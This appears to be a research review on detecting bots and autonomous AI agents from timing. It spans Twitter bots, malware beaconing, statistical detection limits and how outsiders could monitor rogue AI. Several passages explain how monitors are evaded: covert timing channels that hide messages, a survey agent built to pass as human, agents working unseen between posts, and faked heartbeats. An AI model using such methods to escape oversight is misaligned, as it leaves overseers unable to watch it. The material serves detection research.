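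The researchers asked 247 Twitter users to classify accounts, with at least three people judging each one. By majority vote, they recognised 91% of traditional spambots and 92% of real people, but only 24% of newer spambots. The first two figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only participants who did well on test questions made up mostly of traditional bots and real people. Even these participants mostly failed to recognise the newer bots.

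They then tested several detectors on two of the groups, each mixed with an equal number of real people. The table shows the share of bots each detector caught.

| Method | Candidate's retweeters | Amazon spammers |
|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot, the earlier version of Botometer | 21% | 95% |
| A 2013 classifier that used timing, relationships and signs of automation | 17% | 41% |
| Grouping accounts by their use of links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 94% |
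| Comparing the order of accounts' actions | 97% | 86% |

The first two methods assessed accounts one at a time, and the last two compared accounts with one another. To compare the order of actions, the researchers turned each account's record into a string of letters and looked for long sequences that many accounts shared. This method did not use the time between actions.

The comparison favours the group methods, which look for similar accounts, because Cresci and colleagues had labelled the bots by comparing accounts' timelines for similarities. Some of the researchers had also developed the last method in the table. BotOrNot's 95% on the Amazon spammers shows that judging accounts separately could still work well on some of the newer bots.

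Some of the bots called "new" also had older accounts than cruder bots did. The Amazon spammers' accounts dated from 2011 on average, while those of one group of crude scam bots dated from 2014. Twitter had suspended 99% of those scam bots and none of the Amazon spammers, so the operators' approach evidently mattered more than the year the accounts were created.

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes how bots and detectors changed in response to each other. A classifier developed between 2011 and 2013 caught a second wave of bots that had more followers and repeated themselves less, but it failed on a third wave that spread from 2016. Researchers turned to studying groups of accounts, and by 2018 they were publishing more new detectors for groups than for individual accounts. Cresci argues that detection lags behind the bots because researchers usually start work on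 a new detector only after noticing that bots have escaped the old ones.

According to the same review, Twitter removed 5% of newer bots and 60% of older ones. These rates exaggerate the change, because most of the older bots that Twitter removed were fake followers, accounts sold in bulk that hardly did anything. Twitter had suspended only 8.6% of one group of traditional spambots created around 2009.

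### The same accounts in two elections

Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019) followed the same accounts over time in *Evolution of bot and human behavior during elections*, which gives better evidence of change than comparing different botnets. According to Ferrara's summary of the results in *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019), about 245,000 Twitter accounts discussed both the 2016 US presidential election and the 2018 midterms, and Botometer classed 12.6% of them as bots.

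In 2016, the gaps between bots' tweets clearly differed from those between people's tweets, especially for gaps of ten minutes to three hours. By 2018, a statistical test could not distinguish the two. Ferrara takes this as evidence that bots evolve to escape detection.

Twitter's removal of obvious bots can't explain the difference, because the researchers compared the same surviving accounts in both years. But the 2016 collection had about 8.3 million tweets from these accounts, or 34 per account, while the 2018 one had only 660,000, or 2.7 per account. Both collections included only tweets with certain election keywords, so the gaps between tweets don't show how often an account posted overall. With so few tweets per account in six weeks, a bot with a regular schedule could easily look irregular because most of its posts were about something else and weren't collected.

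The bot labels are another weakness, because Botometer itself uses timing and the researchers appear to have given each account one label for both years. If an operator stopped using software after 2016, the account could still count as a bot in 2018, and the operator's own timing would look like a bot successfully imitating a person.

*Down the bot hole* (2020) covered the year before the midterms and found that bots' activity followed a similar pattern to people's from the start. It concluded that the bots were deliberately imitating people. However, these bots posted a disproportionate number of retweets, so their timing may simply have followed that of the people they retweeted, as MJ Rathbun's timing seems to have followed people's on GitHub.

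### Detectors on unfamiliar bots

A detector can also fail because it was trained on the wrong bots, even if no operator has adapted to it. *LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018) measured this by leaving one botnet out of the training data and testing whether the classifier could recognise it. The study used up to 500 accounts from each of more than a dozen types of bot.

A classifier trained on every type of bot was about 94% accurate. When trained without one type, it caught only 57.5% of that type's accounts on average. The rate ranged from 98% for a botnet that tweeted briefly after creation and then went silent to 0.7% for accounts that promoted a mobile app.

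Adding a few examples of the missing bot type to the training data was often enough to restore detection. The table shows the percentage of bots caught after the researchers added these examples.

| Type of bot | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots that quote Star Wars novels | 59.4% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Promoters of a mobile app | 0.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
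| Older spammers | 1.7% | 10.5% | 49.4% | 81.6% |
| Bots that approached researchers' decoy accounts | 80.0% | 79.9% | 80.7% | 84.3% |

An investigator who finds eight members of a uniform botnet can therefore find most of the rest. The decoy-account bots probably came from many operators, so examples of some bots helped little in finding the others.

Botometer seems to have recovered in the same way. It caught 21% of the Rome candidate's retweeters in the 2017 study. A year later, Echeverría and colleagues found that it classed 92% of the remaining accounts in that group as bots. Its developers had probably added such accounts to its training data after Cresci and colleagues published them. But Botometer flagged only 8% of the accounts that DeBot had identified by their synchronised timing, so either it missed most of them or DeBot was often wrong.

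Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found a similar problem. They trained classifiers on all but one of ten Twitter datasets and tested them on the one left out. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots caught and the share of people correctly cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

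The classifiers scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on six of the ten datasets. They scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on three others, which shared data with the training sets or came from researchers who used similar methods.

Hays and colleagues also showed that a dataset can make detection look easy. In the dataset that Cresci and colleagues published in 2017, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from people with 98% accuracy. Asking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" worked, for example, because Cresci and colleagues had found their human accounts through a project on natural disasters. *BotShape* took its labels from the same dataset.

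These two studies are only indirect evidence about timing, because Hays and colleagues used follower counts and other profile statistics in their tests on unfamiliar data, and Echeverría and colleagues used few timing measures. Timing detectors may still have the same weakness. Hays and colleagues point out that the bots in the *RTbust* dataset were labeled for their suspicious retweet timing, which would make a timing detector look especially accurate on that dataset.

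### Malware that calls home

Detectors and operators have been adapting to each other for longer in network security. Malicious software on an infected computer often contacts its operator's server for instructions, much as a heartbeat wakes an AI agent. Security specialists call this beaconing. Early detectors looked for contacts at fixed intervals, and attack software later commonly varied those intervals at random.

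Adding random variation to a program's timing defeats a search for identical gaps, but it doesn't make the timing look human. Suppose a program contacts its server once an hour on average, and each gap is equally likely to be anything from 48 to 72 minutes, or up to 20% either way. The CoV is then 0.2/√3, or about 0.12, whereas completely random timing would give about 1. Even if the gaps varied evenly between zero and two hours, the CoV would be only 0.58. Measures that tolerate some variation can therefore still find many of these programs if the record is long enough.

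*BAYWATCH* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2016) applied this kind of analysis to more than 30 billion web requests from a company with over 130,000 devices. The researchers report that it reliably exposed malicious beaconing, including cases that existing security systems might overlook. But they needed five months of data and eight stages of filtering, because harmless programs also contact their servers on a schedule, for example to check for updates.

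These false alarms become a serious problem at scale. If each device had ten harmless programs that regularly contact their servers, the company would have 1.3 million regular patterns to rule out. Statistical detection regained much of its ability to recognise automated contact, but an investigator still needs other evidence to decide whether the contact is malicious.

### Messages hidden in the gaps

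Timing tests did worse against operators who designed every gap to look normal. In a hidden timing channel, a sender encodes a message in the gaps between network packets. A short gap might stand for 0 and a long one for 1. The simplest channels are easy to find because their gaps cluster around two lengths.

Gianvecchio and Wang, who also worked on detecting chat bots, showed in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels* (2007) that entropy could reveal several channels that earlier tests missed. A year later, in *Model-Based Covert Timing Channels*, they and two colleagues designed a channel to evade detection. They fitted a statistical model to normal traffic and used it to choose the delays that carried the message. This channel was much harder to detect with the tests then in use and lost only a little of its capacity.

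This is the clearest example of deliberate adaptation here, because the researchers built the channel to resist detection. It is also unusually favourable to the sender, who controls every delay and can copy traffic from the same network. A social media account has to fit its timing around the posts it answers, and an investigator can also read what it writes.

### A survey respondent built to pass

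Online surveys are a recent test of how well AI systems can pass as people. Many surveys pay participants, which gives them a reason to hurry or to let software answer for them. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that existing checks were designed to catch inattentive people, not software that adapts to the checks.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to complete surveys while posing as a human participant. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It also handled logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are meant to expose machines by asking something they can answer but most people can't. It imitated human reading times, typing and mouse movements.

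The 99.8% comes from attention checks, which test the answers, so it does not measure how well the agent evaded timing checks. But because the agent imitates human behaviour, a simple check for impossibly fast typing is much less useful. The commercial browsing agents in *FP-Agent* were easy to recognise by their typing, probably because nobody had designed them to pass as people. That study's near-perfect scores may not apply to an agent like Westwood's.

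Survey researchers had already lost much of their confidence in timing checks. *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research*, a review of earlier studies, classes checks for unusually fast or slow responses as "no longer effective". It rates a sudden rush of completed surveys as a somewhat useful warning, but not enough to catch every threat. As on social media, timing was more useful for examining many participants together than for judging one.

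Survey companies and some researchers objected to Westwood's conclusions. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) accepted that such agents are "virtually undetectable" but argued that the problem could be solved. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued that Westwood and others had overstated the threat and confused separate risks. One member of Rothschild and Barari's team works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

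Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study, also written partly by Prolific employees, that answers that question with "not yet". Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called the analysis "rigorous" but pointed out that coordinated fraud by people was a broader problem.

These objections mainly concern how many people use such agents, whereas Westwood showed what an agent could do, so both sides could be right. The situation may also be changing quickly. In October 2026, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gave estimates of how common the practice is. In a commentary on that study, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) write that participants are already sending agents to answer for them in order to earn a few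 dollars.

Suspicious responses can also come from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation by Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad with limited English who filled in surveys for money. If researchers count these people as confirmed bots when testing a timing check, they will get the wrong error rates.

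Newer defences rely less on timing. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* discusses commercial bot protection, limits on copying and pasting, instructions in images or video, and supervised video calls. Asking participants not to use AI and restricting copying and pasting reduced AI use at least somewhat. But a person can take over from the agent for part of a survey, which makes the session a mix of human and automated activity, like the mixed accounts on Twitter.

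Social media companies face similar adaptation. In July 2026, X (formerly Twitter) posted live updates for 24 hours about its campaign against chatbot spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) presents them as a look at how the spam evolves and how X responds. The updates give some idea of how quickly spammers and X adapt to each other, but they don't test timing methods. A test would require knowing how many spam accounts X missed and how many real users it flagged by mistake.

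### Where timing kept working

Timing methods held up best against operators who were careless or needed a lot of activity. The Russian trolls' schedules stayed visible for years, perhaps because their operators saw little reason to hide them. Malware that randomised its intervals was still more regular than chance. The four accounts that flooded Moltbook with comments changed their pace, but a person typing by hand could not have matched the new pace either.

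Operators who need volume can't easily avoid detection by slowing down. If a customer wants 10,000 retweets in a day, a single account would have to retweet every 8.6 seconds around the clock, which is obviously automated. If each account retweets only 20 times a day, the operator needs 500 accounts. Each account may look normal by itself, but the group still shows evidence of automation because all 500 have to promote the same customer before the same deadline, as the Rome candidate's bots did.

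Timing methods failed or became much weaker when an operator needed little activity and produced it carefully. A survey takes only a few minutes and leaves a short record, and an agent that completes one survey is not part of a group that could expose it. Hidden timing channels carry more traffic, but their designers knew what the tests would measure and could copy the normal pattern.

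## What any timing test can and cannot establish

The hidden timing channels in the previous section got past the tests because their designers copied the gaps in normal traffic. A short mathematical argument gives the best result any test can achieve against an imitation, whether the test uses the CoV, entropy or a neural network.

### How far apart two patterns are

Suppose an analyst knows the probability of every possible timing record for an account run by a person and for one run by an agent. The total variation distance (TV) between these two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of records. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if people and agents never produce the same record.

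A made-up example uses only the gap before a single post:

| Gap before the post | People | Agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Over 60 minutes | 40% | 15% | −25 points |

A test that flags gaps under a minute flags 30% of agents and 10% of people, a difference of 20 percentage points. Flagging all gaps up to an hour flags 85% of agents and 60% of people, a difference of 25 points. No rule gives a larger difference, so the total variation distance (TV) between agents and people is 0.25.

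The general proof takes three steps:

1. A test picks out some set of records, A, and flags any account whose record is in A.
2. Its true positive rate is the probability that an agent's record is in A, and its false positive rate is the probability that a person's record is.
3. The TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any set, so the difference for A can't be larger. Therefore, true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV.

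Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves that a test can reach this limit by flagging exactly those records that are more likely to come from an agent than from a person. The share of agents it misses and the share of people it flags then add up to 1 − TV, the lowest total possible.

The share of agents a test catches can exceed the share of people it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' timing distributions. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used this limit to argue that text detectors would get worse as language models improved, but it holds for any two distributions. A test that catches 90% of agents and flags only 1% of people needs a TV of at least 0.89. If agents imitate people's timing perfectly, the TV is 0, and every test flags agents as often as people.

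A test that performs badly doesn't prove that the total variation distance (TV) between agents' and people's records is small, because the test may be ignoring useful parts of the record. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) applies the same limit to monitors that watch programs written by AI agents. When the researchers changed the rules of a video game, the programs' own checks missed 52% of the resulting failures, while a simple rule based on the score missed 7% using the same records.

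For a set of office tasks, however, the researchers' general monitor missed 61% of failures because it didn't record the details that had changed, and a better formula would not have fixed that. Timing tests can likewise fail either because the formula overlooks a pattern in the data or because the data don't contain the needed information. *RTbust* used full sequences of timestamps to find bots that summary statistics had missed, but no formula can recover an operator's message from a list of posting times.

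### When people differ from one another

The calculation so far treats people as one group with one known pattern. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) shows what happens when some people resemble AI much more than others do. The paper is about student essays, but its argument also applies to timing.

Suppose a share π of people have timing within a TV of δ of an agent's. By the limit above, a test that catches a share β of agents must flag at least β − δ of these people. Even if it never flags anyone else, its average false positive rate is at least:

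π × (β − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within 0.05 of AI text. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays then wrongly flags at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, of honest ones. Garland chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured the equivalents for timing. But if only 2% of people had timing this close to an agent's, because they worked nights or scheduled their posts, a detector with the same detection rate would wrongly flag at least 1.5% of all people.

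A platform could instead promise that nobody would have more than a 1% risk of being falsely flagged. If the person most similar to an agent is within 0.05 of it, the test can catch at most 6% of agents. Better software can't raise this limit while the people and the evidence stay the same.

Comparing each person's activity with their own past can help. A night worker who has posted at 4 a.m. for years would not look suspicious, and studies by Aledavood and colleagues found that daily calling habits were fairly stable. This comparison would help find an account that an agent took over, but not one that an agent had run since its creation.

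Garland also recommends measuring false positives separately for each group of students. For a timing test, the important groups would include night workers, people who share an account and people who use scheduling tools. The average false positive rate could be low even if the rate for night workers were very high.

### How many events a test needs

A small difference in timing becomes easier to detect as the record gets longer. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out that the total variation distance between two sources approaches 1, the value at which they can be told apart perfectly, exponentially as the number of independent samples grows. An imperfect imitation of human timing can therefore pass a test on ten posts and fail it on a thousand.

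The speed depends on how much information each event provides. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability that an agent's event has the value x, and q(x) is the probability that a person's does. The unit is the nat.

Suppose people write 5% of their posts between midnight and 8 a.m., while an agent that posts evenly around the clock writes a third of its posts then. The agent's posts are 6.67 times as likely as a person's to fall in those hours (ln 6.67 = 1.90) and 0.70 times as likely to fall in the rest of the day (ln 0.70 = −0.35). Each of the agent's posts therefore provides an average of (1/3 × 1.90) − (2/3 × 0.35), or about 0.40 nats of evidence.

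An analyst who wants to flag no more than one person in 10,000 can use this as follows:

1. Add up the values for all the posts in a record. If the total is ln 10,000, or 9.21, the whole record is 10,000 times as likely to come from the agent as from a person.
2. Flag only records that reach this total. People produce each of them at most one ten-thousandth as often as the agent does, so the test flags at most one person in 10,000.
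3. The agent's total grows by D per post on average, so it reaches 9.21 after about 9.21 / D posts.

In general, the number of events needed is roughly:

n ≈ ln(1 / false positive rate) / D

This is a practical form of the Chernoff–Stein result that no test can do much better over a long record. If a test may miss a fixed share of agents, its lowest possible false positive rate falls roughly as e^(−nD).

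| Information per event | Events needed for a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Time at five posts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 18 | 4 days |
| 0.4 nats | 23 | 5 days |
| 0.05 nats | 184 | 37 days |
| 0 nats (perfect imitation) | No number is enough | – |

An agent can move far down this table by only partly imitating human timing. If the agent in the example wrote 13% of its posts at night instead of a third, each post would provide slightly less than 0.05 nats of evidence. It would still post at night more than twice as often as people do, but the test would need over a month of data.

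The formula is too optimistic for short records because some agents' totals grow more slowly than average. With 23 posts, the best rule in the example flags accounts with at least seven night posts. It keeps false positives just below one in 10,000 but catches only 69% of the agents. Catching 90% takes 37 posts.

The formula's error can be much larger if the test must miss very few agents. Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, compare a source that produces a 1 with probability 60% to one that does so with probability 25%. For 50 observations, the formula predicts a false positive rate of about one in a million, but the lowest rate a test can achieve while missing at most 1.6% of cases is about one in 1,000. *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* (2026) derives upper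 and lower bounds on the number of observations needed when an analyst fixes both error rates in advance.

All these calculations assume that events are independent, which is a poor description of how people post. Someone who stays up late once and writes seven posts would fail the 23-post test, even though one late night isn't seven separate pieces of evidence. If people wrote all five of their daily posts in one sitting, each day would count as roughly one observation, and the 37 days in the table would become about six months. Sadasivan and colleagues raise a similar objection to the result about longer samples, because sentences in one document are also related.

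*The Generalized Chernoff-Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (2025) extends the result to observations that depend on one another by comparing the probabilities of whole records instead of adding up single events. The analyst then needs to know how each person's actions depend on earlier ones, which is much harder to estimate than the share of posts made at night.

The order of the gaps between actions can expose an agent that imitates a person's timing. Suppose the agent picks each gap at random from a real person's record. The lengths of its gaps match the person's, so a test that considers each gap separately can't tell the two apart. But if the person's short gaps tend to come one after another, the agent's gaps lack that pattern, and a test of the order could detect the difference.

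### When few accounts are agents

As with bots on Twitter, even a test with a low false positive rate flags mostly people if agents are rare. Suppose 1% of a million accounts are agents, and a test catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 agents and 9,900 of the 990,000 people, so more than half of the flagged accounts belong to people.

| Share of agents | False positive rate | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
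|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The last row uses the rate of one in 10,000 from the previous calculation. If agents become ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to be ten times lower to keep about the same share of flags that are correct. This requires another 2.3 nats of evidence (ln 10), or 46 more posts per account at 0.05 nats per post.

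*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same point about computer security. Axelsson imagined a small network with a million log records a day, of which 20 came from break-ins. Even if a detector flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson doubted that detectors could flag so few harmless records while still catching most break-ins.

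Common measures of a detector's accuracy can hide a drop in precision when bots are rare. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts, 40% of them bots. They then resampled the accounts so that only 15% were bots, which they took to be closer to the share on Twitter as a whole. The AUC stayed at 0.85 because it doesn't depend on how common bots are. The area under the precision–recall curve, which does, fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

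Researchers often want to find out what share of accounts are agents. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that measuring this share with a bot detector is circular, because the best cut-off depends on the true share, and researchers who expect many bots choose a low cut-off and therefore find many.

Researchers can avoid this circularity if they know the test's error rates from other accounts:

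share of agents = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the table's first row, the test flags 1.89% of all accounts, and the formula correctly gives the share that are agents as (1.89 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 1%. But when agents are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change this estimate a lot. If the false positive rate were really 1.5% instead of 1%, the same flags would mean that only 0.44% of accounts were agents. The formula is therefore of little use unless researchers have measured the false positive rate very precisely, on people similar to those they are studying.

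Timing is more useful after other evidence has narrowed the search. If one in five accounts reported for spam is an agent, about 96% of the reported accounts that the same test flags would be agents. This assumes that the reports were not based on timing, and that the people who run reported accounts don't post more like agents than other people do.

### What imitation costs

An agent that keeps human hours and a human pace gives up most of its visible output. For example, an agent that could act once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, loses 97% of its output if it limits itself to 40 actions a day to look like a busy person. Its operator would need 36 such accounts to match the original output, and tests for shared timing might then detect the group.

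Slowing agents down to pass a timing test limits how much their operator can post only if new accounts are expensive or hard to get. On Moltbook, Li notes, anyone could have registered more agents with a simple automated loop.

An agent could also add a few actions to an account that a person already uses. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (2019) analyses a similar problem, in which a sender slips extra packets into someone else's network traffic while an observer counts the total. If the normal traffic is random and averages N packets over some period, the actual number typically varies by about √N, so the number of extra packets the sender can hide grows only in proportion to √N.

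If a person averages 100 posts in a period, the total typically varies by about 10. Over a period 100 times as long, the average is 10,000 and the variation is about 100. An agent can therefore hide only ten times as many extra posts in 100 times as much activity. This assumes the observer knows the person's normal rate exactly. People post more during holidays or big news events, so an agent could probably hide more extra posts than this.

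These drawbacks matter to a spammer, who needs volume, but not to an operator who can do the damage with one or two actions. Publishing a stolen password takes one post, and MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh was one blog post with a link. Even at 0.5 nats per event, a test needs about 18 events, so it will have little evidence about an agent that does harm in its first three actions.

Some agents also have no deadline. One expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argued that such an agent could divide a large task into ordinary steps. Its timing might then resemble a person's even if it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

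Limiting an agent's visible actions does not limit the work it does between them. An agent that posts 40 times over 16 hours has an average of 24 minutes between posts. At 50 tokens per second, the example speed used earlier, it could write 72,000 tokens in that time, or about 54,000 words. The forum's timestamps would be the same if the agent had been idle between posts.

That work can include actions elsewhere. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains that OpenClaw can control a web browser, run commands on its owner's computer and send messages through several services. A forum, a code-hosting site and an e-mail provider would each see only part of this. The agent could act slowly on each site and still do far more in total than any person could.

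### Who decided to act

Even a perfect measurement of an account's schedule leaves open who decided on each action, because prompted and unprompted agents can both produce either pattern:

| | Regular timing | Irregular timing |
|---|---|---|
| A person prompts each action | The owner gives an instruction at 9:00 and 17:00 every day | The owner gives instructions whenever an idea comes up |
| The agent acts without prompting | A scheduler wakes the agent at fixed intervals | Messages or alerts from other services wake the agent |

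Prompted and unprompted activity can produce identical timestamps in either column of the table. When they do, the total variation distance between their timing distributions is 0, so a longer record doesn't help tell them apart. Li concedes that an operator may prompt an agent at regular heartbeat intervals, but the Moltbook classification counts such an agent as autonomous.

A person can also decide on an action that a program carries out later. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's cron jobs can run just once, for example 20 minutes after someone sets them up, so an owner can set up a single post in the evening and have it appear at 3 a.m.

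Daily rhythms have the same weakness. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examined 20 of the most active Moltbook agents and found that none spread its activity evenly over the day. Several did most of their posting and commenting within two to six hours. This doesn't prove that unprompted agents have such rhythms, because the study didn't establish who was prompting them. With enough data, the test for even activity also detects tiny departures from an even spread, and even an agent with an hourly entropy of 4.56 bits out of a possible 4.58 failed it.

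Quiet hours are a doubtful sign of human control. Luo and colleagues' warning signs included making less than 10% of posts between midnight and 8 a.m. Eastern time and being inactive for more than 12 hours in a row. An agent that a scheduler wakes once a day at noon Eastern time would show both. It might also show a third, very uneven hourly activity, which would be enough to exclude it even if nobody had prompted it since its owner set it up.

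The platform, rather than the owner or the agent, may set an agent's schedule. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how Moltbook's agents regularly downloaded the site's instructions and followed them as a checklist, so a new heartbeat interval could change the rhythm of thousands of agents at once. Their timestamps would then be better evidence of Moltbook's policy than of who was directing them.

Regular timing could still be useful evidence if it were much more common among unprompted agents than among prompted ones. Suppose 40% of unprompted agents post regularly, compared with 5% of agents that people prompt each time. Finding regular timing would then multiply by 8 the odds that an agent is unprompted. An initial probability of 50% would rise to 89%.

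More timestamps would make the analyst surer that the timing is regular, but that alone could not raise the probability above 89%, because the other 11% is the chance that a person is prompting the agent on a schedule. None of the studies described so far measured how common regular timing is in either group, so the real multiplier could be much higher than 8 or close to 1.

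## Expert judgement and alternatives for monitoring deployed agents

Public timestamps can't show who decided on an action, but some organisations hold better records. A forum's operator can see when an account logged in, and the company whose model powers an agent can often read the instruction that started its work. How much timing adds therefore depends on which records the observer can access.

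### Four observers

| Observer | Times it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | Public posts, comments and code submissions | Reading, private messages, the operator's instructions |
| Platform | Every action on its own site, including logins and page views | Activity on other sites, the operator's instructions |
| Cloud host | Network traffic to and from the rented computer that runs the agent | The content of encrypted traffic, agents on people's own computers |
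| Model provider | Every call to its model, along with the text | Calls to other companies' models |

Suppose an owner tells an agent at 21:40 to answer everyone in a forum discussion. The agent loads the page, calls its language model 12 times over three minutes, and submits four replies. A researcher sees four comments at 21:43. The forum's operator also sees the page load at 21:40, and the cloud host sees 12 exchanges with the model provider. Only the provider can read the owner's instruction. If a heartbeat had started the same work at 21:40, the researcher's, forum's and cloud host's records could look exactly the same.

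Even the provider may see only part of an agent's work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found nine that let users choose between models from different companies. If an agent alternates between two companies' models, each company sees only the work done by its own model. If the agent's operator runs a downloaded model, no provider sees any of the work.

Companies that carry traffic for many websites can compare an agent's visits to different sites. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind their company's network. Comparing visits across these sites makes it harder for an agent to hide a large amount of work by acting slowly on each one, but Cloudflare can't follow the agent to sites that use other networks.

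### What experts said in 2026

*Signals in the Noise* asks how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. Bollinger and four colleagues wrote it through a programme at Arcadia Impact, drawing on interviews with 14 experts. The three experts who assessed the chapter on behaviour all doubted that timing could be a main signal.

Their reasons differed. A cybersecurity professional pointed out that attackers, like malware writers, had already learned to randomise their timing. A researcher who studies security threats expected a rogue AI to work in the daytime and pause overnight. An AI safety researcher argued, as described in the previous section, that an agent with no deadline might look human without trying.

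Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI system might leave. They rate only one, continuous activity at a non-human pace, as "low" value for detection, because it is "easily mimicked". They still think timing could catch systems that are unsophisticated or at an early stage.

The four experts interviewed for the chapter on infrastructure had more mixed views. The chapter lists round-the-clock activity and posts made within a single millisecond as useful warning signs. But a software engineer called it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, because agents increasingly use the same devices and websites. The engineer recommended watching for harmful behaviour, whether an agent or a person is responsible.

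The three experts on behaviour preferred to examine what a system produces. They suggested two signs of an autonomous AI:

- **Doing far more than the task requires.** A human attacker might disguise one function in a program, while an AI might disguise the entire program.
- **Using great skill for a trivial goal.** An attack as sophisticated as a government's would be suspicious if its target had hardly any defences.

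Both signs could be good evidence that an AI system did the work, but they are weaker evidence that it acted without human direction. A person who tells an agent to disguise a program could get the same excessive result. The experts didn't measure how often either sign would produce false alarms.

A cybersecurity director recommended monitoring traffic to model providers to detect systems that rely on the most capable models, calling this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Such models need at least eight to 16 specialised processors, so most agents must send requests to one of a few companies. Someone could avoid those companies by renting that many processors and running a downloaded model, but the cloud host would still see the rented machines running.

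This traffic shows that a computer is using a language model, but a person chatting with an AI assistant produces it too. Outsiders generally can't see this traffic. Bollinger and colleagues say that monitoring it requires no privileged access, yet they also name cloud hosts and model providers as the organisations able to see it. One interviewee thought these companies were "deeply unlikely" to share such data voluntarily.

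The researchers acknowledge that three interviews are a small sample, and they knew of no confirmed attack by a fully autonomous AI on which to test their ideas. One interviewee said that security teams don't usually record whether an attack involved AI, so the evidence for a test is missing. The argument about randomised timing draws on experience with human attackers, while the other arguments are predictions.

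The interviews also covered systems that might try to avoid detection. Many deployed agents have no reason to do so, and timing may work well enough for monitoring them. For example, a company could reasonably investigate if one of its agents normally runs at 09:00 but starts working at 03:00.

### Can people fake a heartbeat?

Li, who is more optimistic about timing, calls the heartbeat a "temporal fingerprint" of autonomous activity and expects the method to work on other platforms with many agents. For the method to keep working once people know about it, a heartbeat would have to be hard to fake.

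The experts worried about agents posing as people, whereas Li's test has to deal with people posing as autonomous agents. This second disguise is very easy:

- A person can write posts in advance and have a scheduling tool publish one every four hours. The CoV is then 0, well inside Li's most regular class.
- An owner can add a request to the checklist that an agent reads at each heartbeat. The agent acts on it the next time it wakes, after an average wait of two hours if it wakes every four.

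In both cases, the only cost is a delay, whereas an agent posing as a person has to give up much of its output.

Few owners of Moltbook accounts had a reason to fake a heartbeat in early February 2026, before Li published the test. But if a platform gave "autonomous" accounts a badge or more visibility, owners would have a clear reason to fake one. So the ease of faking a heartbeat is a bigger problem for future monitoring than for Li's original results.

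### How long agents run without a person

A model provider can measure how long an agent works between messages from a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) does this for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The researchers timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks.

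A person may still be involved during a long turn. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, and an approval doesn't count as the end of a turn. New users let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many were still watching.

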